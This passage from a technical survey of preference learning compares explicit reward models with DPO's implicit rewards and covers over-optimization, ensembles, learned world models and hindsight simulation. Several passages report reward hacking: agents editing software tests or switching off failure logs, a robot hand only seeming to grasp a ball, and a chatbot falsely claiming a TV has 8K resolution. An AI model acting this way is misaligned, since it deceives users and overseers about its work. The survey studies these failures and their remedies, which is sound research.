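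The task is artificial. In every comparison the second token repeats the first, both methods start with the correct weights for the second token, and Shi and colleagues chose the features so that the value of continuing would involve all of them. *DDO-RM* (2026), which proposes a new way to improve a policy with a learned reward model, cites the results as motivation but calls them "deliberately stylized" and does not conclude that reward models always do better. The construction does show that learning to judge outputs can take less data than learning to produce them, as Swamy and colleagues suggested to explain their results with summaries.

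Shi and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Large, using 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from a safety dataset. One set of labels recorded which response was better overall, and another recorded which was safer. Starting from the same language model, they trained a reward model and a DPO policy on each set with nearly identical settings. The reward model was more data-efficient than DPO's implicit reward on both sets of labels, and this advantage appeared as the number of comparisons fell.

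Neither model had a special method for finding a few relevant features, so the advantage does not depend on the impractical learner in the theorem. But the experiment compared two scorers, and a better scorer does not always lead to a better policy. The model was also very small by current standards, and Shi and colleagues did not tune the settings much. The summarization experiments did compare policies, and there the advantage did not grow as comparisons became scarcer.

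### When DPO lowers the expected reward

In Shi and colleagues' first example, DPO fails to improve on the reference policy. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) show in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that DPO can also make the policy worse, depending on how often people compared each pair of responses.

DPO provably picks the implicit reward whose predictions come closest to people's actual choices, weighting each pair by the number of times people compared it. If the policy can represent the true reward, the weights make no difference, because one implicit reward fits every pair exactly. Otherwise some errors remain, and they fall on the pairs that people compared least.

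In the example, the best, middle and worst responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives them equal probabilities, so its expected reward is 1. The policy being trained has only one adjustable number. Changing it in one direction makes the middle response more probable relative to the worst one, and the best response less probable relative to the worst one by the same factor. Changing it in the other direction does the reverse.

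Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the middle response and the worst one. People choose the middle response 73% of the time. With β at 1, DPO matches this by making the middle response 2.7 times as probable as the worst, but this also makes the worst response 2.7 times as probable as the best. The policy then gives the middle response 67% of the time and the best one only 9%. The table shows the expected reward for other mixtures of comparisons, with β at 1 and unlimited data.

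| Pairs that people compared | DPO | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always middle and worst | 0.85 | 1.42 |
| All three pairs equally often | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| Almost always best and middle | 1.20 | 1.42 |

RLHF gets the same result in every row because its reward model has no such restriction here, so it learns the true rewards from any mixture that includes all the pairs.

In this example, the reference policy often produces all three responses, people have compared every pair an unlimited number of times, and the optimizer is perfect. The failure therefore has a different cause from DPO's drift towards responses outside the data, and more comparisons in the same proportions would not help.

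Gopalan and colleagues argue that a language model, though far more complex than a policy with one adjustable number, usually cannot represent the true reward exactly either, because it has far fewer parameters than there are possible pairs of prompts and responses. Some misspecification is therefore likely, but the resulting errors may be small. Their general analysis also assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, whereas developers often use values around 0.1.

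The choice of pairs also matters for RLHF, but for a different reason. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) studies how to allocate a fixed number of labels. It proves matching upper and lower bounds on how far RLHF's policy falls short of the best one, and uses them to derive a rule for picking informative pairs. If the reward class is right, a poor choice of pairs wastes labels, but developers can make up for it by collecting more. In Gopalan and colleagues' example, developers using DPO would have to change the proportions of the pairs instead.

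Gopalan and colleagues propose a correction called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. A penalty restricts these numbers to combinations that would not change the policy RLHF chooses. In the example, the rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are the sum of two parts. The first gives 1.5 points to both the best and the middle response, which cannot affect the policy because the policy cannot favour both at once. The second adds 0.5 for the best response and subtracts 0.5 for the middle one. The adjustable numbers account for the first part, so the policy has to fit only the second, and it raises the best response whichever pairs people compared most.

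In tests on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, training on a general preference dataset raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard multiple-choice questions, from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO, 31.7% with IPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When the training preferences came from other MMLU-Pro questions, AuxDPO's lead over DPO was smaller, at 52% against 46.6%. These tests did not include two-stage RLHF, so they cannot show whether the correction makes up for the missing reward model. AuxDPO may also have done better partly because the extra numbers make training more flexible in other ways.

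## Unfamiliar inputs and over-optimization

A reward model learned from comparisons can fail in two ways once training moves beyond those comparisons. It can misrank unfamiliar responses, such as French text or computer code when it learned only from English conversation. Even if it ranks almost every response correctly, a policy optimized heavily against it can still learn bad behavior, because optimization favors the few responses whose scores are too high.

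Suppose one response in 1,000 is nonsense, and a reward model scores everything else accurately but gives nonsense the highest score. The model still ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly. If a system draws 16 responses and shows the user the one with the highest score, the user sees nonsense 1.6% of the time. If it draws 1,000, this rises to 63%.

### Ranking unfamiliar responses

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit reward models with DPO's implicit reward. Using three training sets and three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, they trained both kinds of reward on one dataset of comparisons at a time, then tested them on new pairs from that dataset and from five others. The two were nearly tied on pairs from the training dataset, where the explicit model was ahead in 52% of the experiments,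 but the explicit model was ahead in over 90% on unfamiliar data. Across five settings with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward's accuracy dropped by 3% on average and 7% at most.

These datasets differed in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also varied each separately. To change the prompts, they trained on summaries of forum posts and tested on summaries of news articles. To change the responses, they kept the same prompts and used responses from a different language model. The implicit reward did worse than the explicit one in both tests.

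A difference of a few points in the scorer's accuracy can matter when it labels a policy's new responses. In a small test of iterative DPO, two rounds with labels from an explicit reward model raised a model's win rate against GPT-4 from 10.1% to 13.9%, while labels from DPO's implicit reward raised it only to 11.1%.

*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models generalize across diverse preferences, shows a larger gap. The implicit reward of Tulu 3, a DPO-trained model built on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 55.4 on one set of scores and 31.1 on another. An explicit reward model built on the same Llama model averaged 68.0 and 46.6. But different developers trained the two models on different data, so the gap cannot be attributed entirely to how the reward is computed.

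Razin and colleagues removed that difficulty. They turned each of six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, into both an explicit and an implicit reward model. The two versions used the same data and the same loss, and differed only in how they computed the reward. The researchers trained one group of models on general chat and the other on mathematics. The table gives the average percentage of pairs that each type ranked correctly, where guessing would score 50%.

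| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
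| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The implicit rewards did worse than the explicit models when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. After training on mathematics, they scored barely above chance on solutions from another benchmark, while the explicit models judged nearly all of them correctly. When the subject changed, the implicit rewards did about as well as the explicit models or better, scoring ten points higher on mathematics and code.

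The results on familiar chat data conflict with the tie that Lin and colleagues found. One reason may be that they gave DPO its own learning rate and a second pass through the data. The results on unfamiliar data are easier to reconcile with theirs, because none of their test sets was specifically about mathematics or code.

### Why wording matters more to an implicit reward

The problem was most extreme in a much simpler experiment. Razin and colleagues wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained both types of reward model to prefer agreement. Both types ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers reworded the responses without changing their meaning, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of pairs correctly.

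The cause lies in how each model computes its score. An explicit reward model first converts the whole response into a long list of numbers, its hidden representation, and then takes a weighted sum of them. If training adjusts only the weights in this sum, a step on one comparison changes the score of any other response in proportion to

representation of that response · (representation of the preferred response − representation of the rejected response)

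The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Language models tend to give similar representations to texts with similar meanings, so training on a comparison in which "Yes" beats "No" also raises the score of "Sure", even if "Sure" never appears in the training data.

An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens, and raising one token's probability means lowering others. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with a single token. It says "Yes" and "Sure" 40% of the time each, and "No" and "Nope" 10% each. A person prefers "Yes" to "No", and training doubles the weight on "Yes" and halves the weight on "No". After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, "Yes" has 59%, "Sure" 30%, "No" 4% and "Nope" 7%. "Sure" and "Nope" have shrunk by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are still equal, and the model has learned nothing about which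 of them is better.

Razin and colleagues prove this for single-token responses, assuming that training doesn't change the hidden representations. The implicit reward's accuracy then stays at 50% on tokens that weren't in the training data, however long training lasts. The explicit reward can rank the same tokens correctly if their representations reflect their meaning.

With longer responses, the implicit reward can move in the wrong direction. A paraphrase of the preferred response contains many tokens that would have fitted in the same places as the original tokens. Raising the probability of the original tokens lowers the probability of these alternatives, which helps explain why accuracy on reworded responses fell so far below 50%. Training changed every parameter in the experiments, so the effect does not depend on the proof's simplifying assumptions.

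Razin and colleagues also ruled out three other explanations. The most popular was that an implicit reward model has a harder task because it must learn to write good responses as well as judge them. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is strong evidence against this, because the implicit reward model judged routes slightly better than the explicit one even though its policy could not produce any correct routes. Razin and colleagues accept that the difficulty of writing may help explain the gap between policies trained with DPO and with RLHF, as Swamy and colleagues proposed. They suggest that DPO's reliance on particular tokens may be another cause.

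The other two explanations concern how the rewards are computed. An implicit reward uses the network's representation after every token, while an explicit one normally uses only the representation after the last. Training explicit models on the representations after every token did not remove the gap. An implicit reward also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability, but dropping the reference policy did not remove the gap either.

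Nobody has yet explained why implicit rewards trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. Until someone does, the evidence supports the fairly narrow conclusion that explicit rewards handle new wording better. This is still useful in preference training, where a policy constantly produces new wordings that the scorer has to evaluate.

### How training finds a reward model's errors

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of over-optimization. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 comparisons labelled by this "gold" model. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models and used the gold model to measure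 the true quality of the language model's responses.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold score well. They used d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one:

picking the best of n responses: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

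The numbers a and b depend on the reward model and its training data. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25 in the first formula, the gold score peaks when d is 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 responses, and falls back to its starting level when d is 4, or about 24 million responses. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

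Two kinds of error produce this curve. The first is random noise. If a learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both vary equally, then on average half of any gain in the score is noise. If the noise is normally distributed, the true reward rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The second kind of error occurs when the relation between score and quality breaks down outside the training data, and quality falls only when this happens. For instance, longer answers may always have been better in the reward model's training comparisons. A policy that keeps lengthening its answers eventually passes the point where more length helps, but the score continues to rise.

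Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) observed this breakdown directly in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They checked a reward model's judgements of the policy's own responses throughout training and found that its accuracy fell towards 50%, or chance level, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculate how much damage such errors do at a given penalty for drift. The best policy for a learned reward is the best policy for the true reward, with each response's probability multiplied by

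exp(error in its score / β)

and then rescaled. If the reward model overrates a response by 1 point, the policy produces it 2.7 times too often with β at 1, relative to responses with accurate scores. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A small error can therefore be harmless under a strong penalty and disastrous under a weak one.

Better reward models delay the decline. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models and more comparisons both raised gold scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned very little. A larger policy gained less from training but did not over-optimize more, at least between 1.2 and 6 billion parameters.

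A reward model that ranks test pairs more accurately is not always better to train against. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian et al., 2026) reviews work on reward models that write out their reasoning before scoring. These models were consistently more accurate on validation tasks than models that only gave an answer, but their advantage shrank during policy training and often reversed.

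Gao and colleagues warned that their formulas might fail for policies that can actively manipulate the reward, since their own policies were too weak to do so. Wang and colleagues describe such manipulation as a current problem for AI agents. An agent whose reward depends on passing software tests can edit the tests or switch off the log that would record its failures. A smooth curve from earlier training would not predict when an agent will start doing this.

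### The same decline without a reward model

Over-optimization occurs with DPO even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarize forum posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method that stops widening the gap between two responses once it reaches a set margin. They tried seven values of β for each method and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset.

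Quality rose, then fell as the policy moved away from the reference, as it had in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the new win rates reasonably well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. With weak penalties for drift, most policies performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse.

The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, began to decline almost at once. Larger models held up better, and IPO did better than DPO and SLiC. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or no over-optimization when trained with IPO. This result seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' description of the eventual decline as a "structural guarantee" of optimizing a simplified objective. More training or a weaker penalty might have produced a decline, but nobody has shown that one must occur.

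DPO trains the policy only on recorded responses, so the policy does not learn to exploit errors in a fixed scorer. It can still go wrong because many policies fit the comparisons equally well, as in the example with responses A, B and C. In a small artificial task with a single recorded comparison, DPO, IPO and SLiC all shifted substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

Response length also contributes to over-optimization, as it does with reward models. The implicit rewards of smaller models followed length more closely. But correcting for length did not prevent the decline, and may have made it worse.

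Developers would find it hard to notice the decline from the training statistics. For models of a given size, neither the accuracy of the implicit reward nor the loss was clearly related to the quality of the policy. The probability of the preferred responses doesn't show when the decline begins either, because it fell both while the policy was improving and after it started getting worse. To find out when to stop training, developers have to generate new responses and have someone judge them.

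*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) traces over-optimization in RLHF and DPO to the fact that both treat the estimated reward as exact. If one response has an estimated reward of 1.0, give or take 0.1, and another has 1.2, give or take 1, both methods favour the second, although the first is the safer choice. The paper adds pessimism to DPO, so that uncertain estimates count for less. Unlike earlier pessimistic versions, this one can be used without any knowledge of where the recorded responses came from, which suits developers who train on public datasets of uncertain origin.

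### Ensembles of reward models

A common way to measure uncertainty in explicit reward models is to train several and see where they disagree. Suppose three reward models score a sound answer at 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and score gibberish at 5, 4 and −1. The gibberish has the higher average, but a policy trained on the lowest score would favor the sound answer. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested using the lowest score and a milder rule that lowers the average when the models disagree. Both reduced over-optimization in experiments with a gold reward model.

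Each additional reward model takes memory and computation. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduces both by giving a single network three output layers, each of which produces its own score. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with PPO on these scores reached a gold score similar to that of a policy trained with three complete reward models.

Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble reveals only the errors they don't share. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles did better than single reward models, especially when the members came from separately pretrained language models instead of separate fine-tuning runs of the same one. But the policy still exploited the ensembles because all the members made similar mistakes. If every member learned from the same comparisons that long answers are better,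 they will all give padded answers high scores.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that averaging more reward models brings the policy closer to the best one for the true reward. The remaining shortfall shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models, so quadrupling the number of models halves it. But the proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average, which Eisenstein and colleagues found does not hold in practice. If a hundred reward models each overrate padding by 1 point, their average does too.

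Ono and colleagues compared a cautious ensemble with a single reward model under equal conditions. They trained with a variant of GRPO, and the ensemble had three smaller members, so its total size was about the same as the single model's. They also tested their own method, SignCert-PO, which uses a single reward model. The method calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change before a response with an above-average score dropped below average, or the reverse. The smaller the change needed, the less weight the response gets in training, and for the most doubtful responses the method reverses the update. The table shows how often a gold reward model preferred the policy's responses to the reference responses in three of the six settings.

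| Training | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | General instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% |
| Single reward model | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% |
| Ensemble of three smaller reward models | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% |
| SignCert-PO | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% |

The ensemble helped on general instructions, where training against a single reward model had made the policy worse than it was at the start. On summaries it did worse than the single model in all four settings, so three weak reward models can evidently be worse than one good one. Using larger models in the ensemble did not help on summaries for the Pythia model. SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in most settings, but it corrects only errors about whether a response is above or below average. The researchers also used the gold model to choose the settings for every method,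 which developers with only human raters could not easily do.

### New comparisons, stronger penalties and earlier stopping

Another remedy is to keep the reward model up to date by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest responses and retraining on them. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If k reward models in turn each guide an equal share of the total distance d, the final gold score rises by

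b × d × log k

The second reward model adds 0.69 × b × d, the third 0.41 and the fourth 0.29, so returns diminish quickly. Retraining does not reduce the part of the loss that comes from random noise. The estimate assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) later ran such rounds with a gold reward model. Over-optimization decreased with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds. Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the most reliable approach, although it left less room for optimization. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) replaces full retraining of the reward model with small, frequent updates that use information from the current policy.

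A stronger penalty for drift is easier to apply, since it requires no new data. But in Gao and colleagues' experiments, it did not improve the gold score that a policy reached at a given distance from its starting point. It only made the policy stop sooner, much as ending training early would. They cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found another limitation of the penalty. At every KL divergence they tested, PPO and GRPO gained much less reward than the theoretical maximum, while picking the best of many responses came close to it. Evidently, much of the drift that the penalty allows in reinforcement learning comes from changes that do not raise the reward.

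Some penalty still seems necessary. When Ono and colleagues set β to 0.001, the gold score collapsed with both ordinary training and SignCert-PO. With β at 0.01, the gold score still peaked and then fell under ordinary training, but not under SignCert-PO. Ordinary training's peak score was also lower than SignCert-PO's final score.

Nearly all of these experiments use a larger model's judgement as the truth, but real raters can be wrong about what they see. Gao and colleagues cite early work on human comparisons in which a robotic hand learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball. Every reward model in an ensemble trained on those comparisons would have scored the hand highly, and new comparisons from the same raters would have repeated the mistake.

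## Learning a model of the environment

A reward model can score a clip of a robot's behaviour only after something else has produced the clip. Christiano and colleagues (2017) trained policies in simulators and games that programmers had already written. Most kitchens and hospital wards have no such simulator, and training in the real place takes time and can break things or hurt people. A learned world model, which predicts how the environment changes after an action, can take the simulator's place. The system can use it to generate imagined clips for people to compare and to test plans before acting.

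### From recorded movements to a plan

In MoP-RL, the method proposed in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, the robot first explores, either by moving at random or by using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It records each state, action and next state. A neural network learns to predict the next state from the current state and action. Applying this network repeatedly turns any sequence of actions into an imagined trajectory. A person compares pairs of these trajectories, and a reward model learns from the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry formula.

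To act, the robot searches for the sequence of actions with the highest predicted total reward:

r(s₀, a₁) + r(ŝ₁, a₂) + r(ŝ₂, a₃) + …

Here s₀ is the robot's current state, and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ are the states that the world model predicts after the first and second actions. MoP-RL searches for a plan with the cross-entropy method. It draws a batch of random action sequences, keeps the ones with the highest predicted reward, draws a new batch that resembles them, and repeats. The robot uses model predictive control, meaning that it carries out only the first action of the final plan, observes the result and plans again.

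The search also produces the trajectories that people compare. Early batches contain mostly poor plans and later ones contain better plans, so two plans from different batches usually differ enough for people to judge between them. MoP-RL picks the pairs whose comparison should reveal the most about the person's preferences. The last batches contain the plans that the current reward model rates highest, so people soon see its mistakes and can correct them.

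### Human judgements and practice in the environment

Preference learning requires both comparisons from people and trajectories that the robot carries out in the environment. A world model mainly reduces the number of trajectories needed. Experiments compared MoP-RL with PEBBLE, a model-free method that also explores before it learns from comparisons. Both methods got the same number of comparisons on each task.

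| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE: exploration + training trajectories | PEBBLE result | MoP-RL: exploration + training trajectories | MoP-RL result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, position given as coordinates | 60 | 150 + 200 | 100% success | 1,000 + 30 | 100% success |
| Maze, seen as images | 1,000 | 5,000 + 3,300 | 0% success | 2,000 + 800 | 25% success |
| Robot arm scratching an itch | 80 | 150 + 100 | Reward −46.1 | 2,500 + 8 | Reward −26.9 |

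In the first maze, MoP-RL needed far fewer training trajectories than PEBBLE, but it had already used 1,000 to learn the world model. For a single user, it therefore needed about three times as many trajectories in total. The advantage comes from reusing the world model for other users. If PEBBLE's exploration can also be reused, the two methods need the same total number of trajectories for five users, and MoP-RL saves 170 for each additional user.

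MoP-RL needed less of both kinds of practice in the image maze, though the PEBBLE paper had tested its method only on simpler inputs. A program that never made mistakes gave all the answers. The itch-scratching averages come from only four runs per method.

Ten demonstrations raised MoP-RL's success rate in the image maze from 25% to 69%. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the demonstrations, ran it inside the world model with varying amounts of random noise, and automatically ranked the less noisy trajectories higher. These rankings provided rough initial training for the reward model without any human comparisons or further practice in the environment.

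### Saving comparisons

Knowledge of the environment can also reduce the number of comparisons needed, for example by helping to choose better questions. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents Sim-OPRL, which learns a world model from a fixed dataset and asks for preferences between simulated trajectories. It earned higher rewards than an earlier offline method and needed far fewer comparisons. The tests included a simulation of patients with sepsis, where trial and error on real patients would be unacceptable. A method that could keep interacting with the environment needed even fewer comparisons, because it improved its world model as it did so.

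The reward model itself can also learn how the environment works. A policy in training passes through many thousands of states, and people judge only a small fraction of them. REED, the method introduced in *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022), uses all of this experience. It trains part of the reward network to represent each state and action in a way that makes the next state easy to predict. A final layer then learns rewards from the same representation. Two actions with similar outcomes should get similar representations, so a judgement about one also affects the predicted reward for the other.

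The table shows results for three simulated walking and running robots, using the better of two versions of REED for each robot. Each score is the average reward during training, as a percentage of the reward earned by a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | PEBBLE, 50 comparisons | PEBBLE with REED, 50 comparisons | PEBBLE, 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 21% | 66% | 74% |
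| Four-legged walker | 38% | 83% | 56% |
| Running cheetah | 35% | 70% | 86% |

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, conclude that 50 comparisons with REED are as effective as 500 without it. This is true for the four-legged robot and roughly true for the others. They also tried an extra training task that involved altered images instead of predictions, but it made almost no difference when comparisons were scarce, so the benefit seems to come from learning the dynamics.

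The gains were smaller on tasks where a robot arm had to handle objects. One version of REED often failed completely on these tasks because it gave every state the same representation, which made the next state's representation trivial to predict. The policy also still has to learn by practising in the environment, because REED uses its predictions only to shape the reward model, not to plan.

### Judging behaviour before it happens

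If people can judge imagined behaviour, a system can learn that something is dangerous without doing it. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a method called ReQueST around this idea. It synthesizes four kinds of trajectory for a person to label as good, unsafe or neutral. Some are trajectories on which several reward models disagree, and some are unlike anything the person has labelled before. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes reward hacking, or the lowest, which adds examples of danger. In each case ReQueST maximizes

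usefulness of the question + λ × log-probability of the trajectory under the world model

A large λ keeps the trajectories realistic, while a small one allows stranger and possibly more informative questions.

In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a goal without entering a trap. It trained near the goal but started near the trap when tested. Methods that used only questions about behaviour the agent had carried out never learned about the trap, and their agents ended up in it 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognized every unsafe state, and its agent avoided them all. Reddy and colleagues designed this task to favour questions about places the agent had never been, and ReQueST succeeded with λ at zero. In a car-racing game with similar training and test conditions, strictly realistic trajectories worked best. Simulated users answered the questions in both tasks.

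In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the work with real people, in a 3D game where the agent has to eat three apples without falling off a platform. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the platform to provide data for the world model. Judging 700 short clips generated by the model then took only 10 hours. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing from moment to moment.

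The resulting agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. A model-free agent trained on the true rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. ReQueST training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them accidents by the contractors as they explored.

In another version of the game, the model-free agent's reward depended on the distance between two movable blocks, so the agent learned to push the blocks apart instead of eating apples. The ReQueST agent learned its rewards from people's judgements of imagined clips, some of which showed it too close to the blocks, and it was the only agent that could do the task.

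Planning was slow, however, and the agent took about 15 minutes to play a 15-second game even with 50 machines working in parallel. In ReQueST and MoP-RL, people also have to wait while the system generates clips, retrains the reward model and generates more clips. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) avoids this wait by having a person drive a car for a few minutes in the learned simulator, where leaving the road does no harm. All the comparisons are between clips from these drives.

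In DROPJ, users also give the reason for each choice. If a person prefers one clip because the other is unsafe, the training label might be 1, meaning complete preference. For an ordinary preference it might be 0.75, which corresponds to a smaller gap in reward. In tests with real users, the drives reduced computation, and the reasons made the car safer in the respects users named but sometimes worsened its performance or other aspects of safety.

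### How planners exploit a world model's errors

A plan can get a high predicted reward because it is good or because the world model is wrong about it. Suppose a world model of a maze shows a gap where the real maze has a wall, and one random plan in 100 goes through that gap to reach the goal. A planner that considers 128 plans, as Rahtz and colleagues' did, will find at least one such plan 72% of the time, and will probably choose it. Researchers call this model exploitation. It resembles over-optimization against a reward model, but it can happen even when the reward model is perfect.

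*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of how models rank policies. A learned world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

J_true(π) > J_true(π′) but J_learned(π′) > J_learned(π)

where J is the expected total reward according to each model. The paper proves that large sets of policies always contain such a pair, unless one of the models values all the policies equally or both rank them identically. Considering only a short list of policies does not guarantee safety either. For reward functions it nearly always leaves room for an imperfect one that never reverses the true ranking, but the paper found no such guarantee for world models.

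The theorem does not show that the reversal is large or that a planner will find it. The paper also derives a planning horizon within which exploitation, under a looser definition, cannot occur. Short plans help because prediction errors accumulate. If each prediction has an independent 99% chance of being right, every prediction will be right in 61% of 50-step plans and 37% of 100-step plans.

Rahtz and colleagues saw such errors in their game. Apples appeared and disappeared in the world model, and long predictions sometimes became a jumble of colours. The simulation was therefore not accurate enough to show whether an agent was ready for use. They ended up choosing the reward model's settings by how well agents did in the actual game, which would defeat the purpose in a dangerous environment.

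The usual remedy is pessimism. A planner can subtract a penalty from the predicted reward where several world models disagree, or end a simulated rollout once the disagreement gets too large. Sim-OPRL also relies on pessimism. However, pessimism also makes the system avoid unfamiliar plans that would have worked.

### Repairing the world model with preferences

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, try to correct the errors instead. Few people can demonstrate expert driving, but almost anyone can see that a car should not pass through a wall. RENEW shows a person two imagined clips and asks which is more realistic. It then trains the world model with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the clip's log-probability replaces its reward:

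P(clip 1 judged more realistic) = σ(log-probability of clip 1 − log-probability of clip 2)

Suppose the world model predicts that an agent walking into a wall has a 60% chance of passing through and a 20% chance of stopping. By this formula, there is a 25% chance that a person would choose the clip in which the agent stops. If the person chooses that clip, training makes stopping more probable relative to passing through.

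The wording of the question can affect which clip people choose. A person who is asked which clip shows better progress through the maze may well choose the one in which the agent goes through the wall, because it reaches the goal sooner. Ordinary preference comparisons of imagined clips could therefore teach a reward model to favour the world model's errors.

Learning dynamics from scratch takes many more comparisons than observed transitions, because a comparison reveals only which of two guesses is better, while an observed transition contains the whole next state. In small grid games, Bhamidipaty and colleagues needed about a million comparisons to roughly match the accuracy from 1,000 observed transitions. RENEW therefore starts with a trained world model and asks mainly about situations where three versions of it disagree.

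RENEW made repairs to the world model much more efficient. With 1,600 comparisons, it raised the share of correct predictions in 10-by-10 mazes from 87.6% to 97.2%, while spreading the questions evenly raised it to 93.2%. In 20-by-20 mazes, RENEW raised the share from 87.9% to 94.9%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, RENEW improved the world model, while evenly spread questions made it worse.

A program that knew the true dynamics answered all the questions, so the experiments do not show how well people would answer them. The experiments also measured prediction errors but did not test whether a planner still exploited them. Even at 94.9% accuracy, a 20-step plan would contain at least one wrong prediction about 65% of the time if errors were equally likely at every step.

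### Consequences outside a conversation

A world model adds little when a chatbot writes a single reply, since there is almost no environment to predict. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* includes this as a special case, in which only the immediate reward counts. A policy's value then does not depend on how the environment changes, so errors in a world model make no difference.

The value of advice often depends on what happens after someone follows it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a customer who asks a chatbot for a television with 8K resolution. If the chatbot falsely says that a certain television has it, the customer may leave the conversation satisfied and regret the purchase later. A rater who scores the conversation immediately has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the chatbot can influence that prediction. Training on such ratings therefore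 rewards the chatbot for raising false hopes.

Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) delays the rating until after the outcome has been simulated. A simulated customer talks to the chatbot and decides what to buy, and a world model simulates the result. An evaluator then compares the chatbot's service with an alternative. The same large language model, Llama 3.1 70B, served as both evaluator and world model. The comparisons can train a policy either with PPO and a reward model or directly with DPO. The finished chatbot doesn't need the world model, which is used only to collect feedback.

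Liang and colleagues tested two DPO-trained chatbots on 200 people in simulated shopping tasks. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met their requirements, and then rated the service again. True utility was −1 for buying an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

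| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

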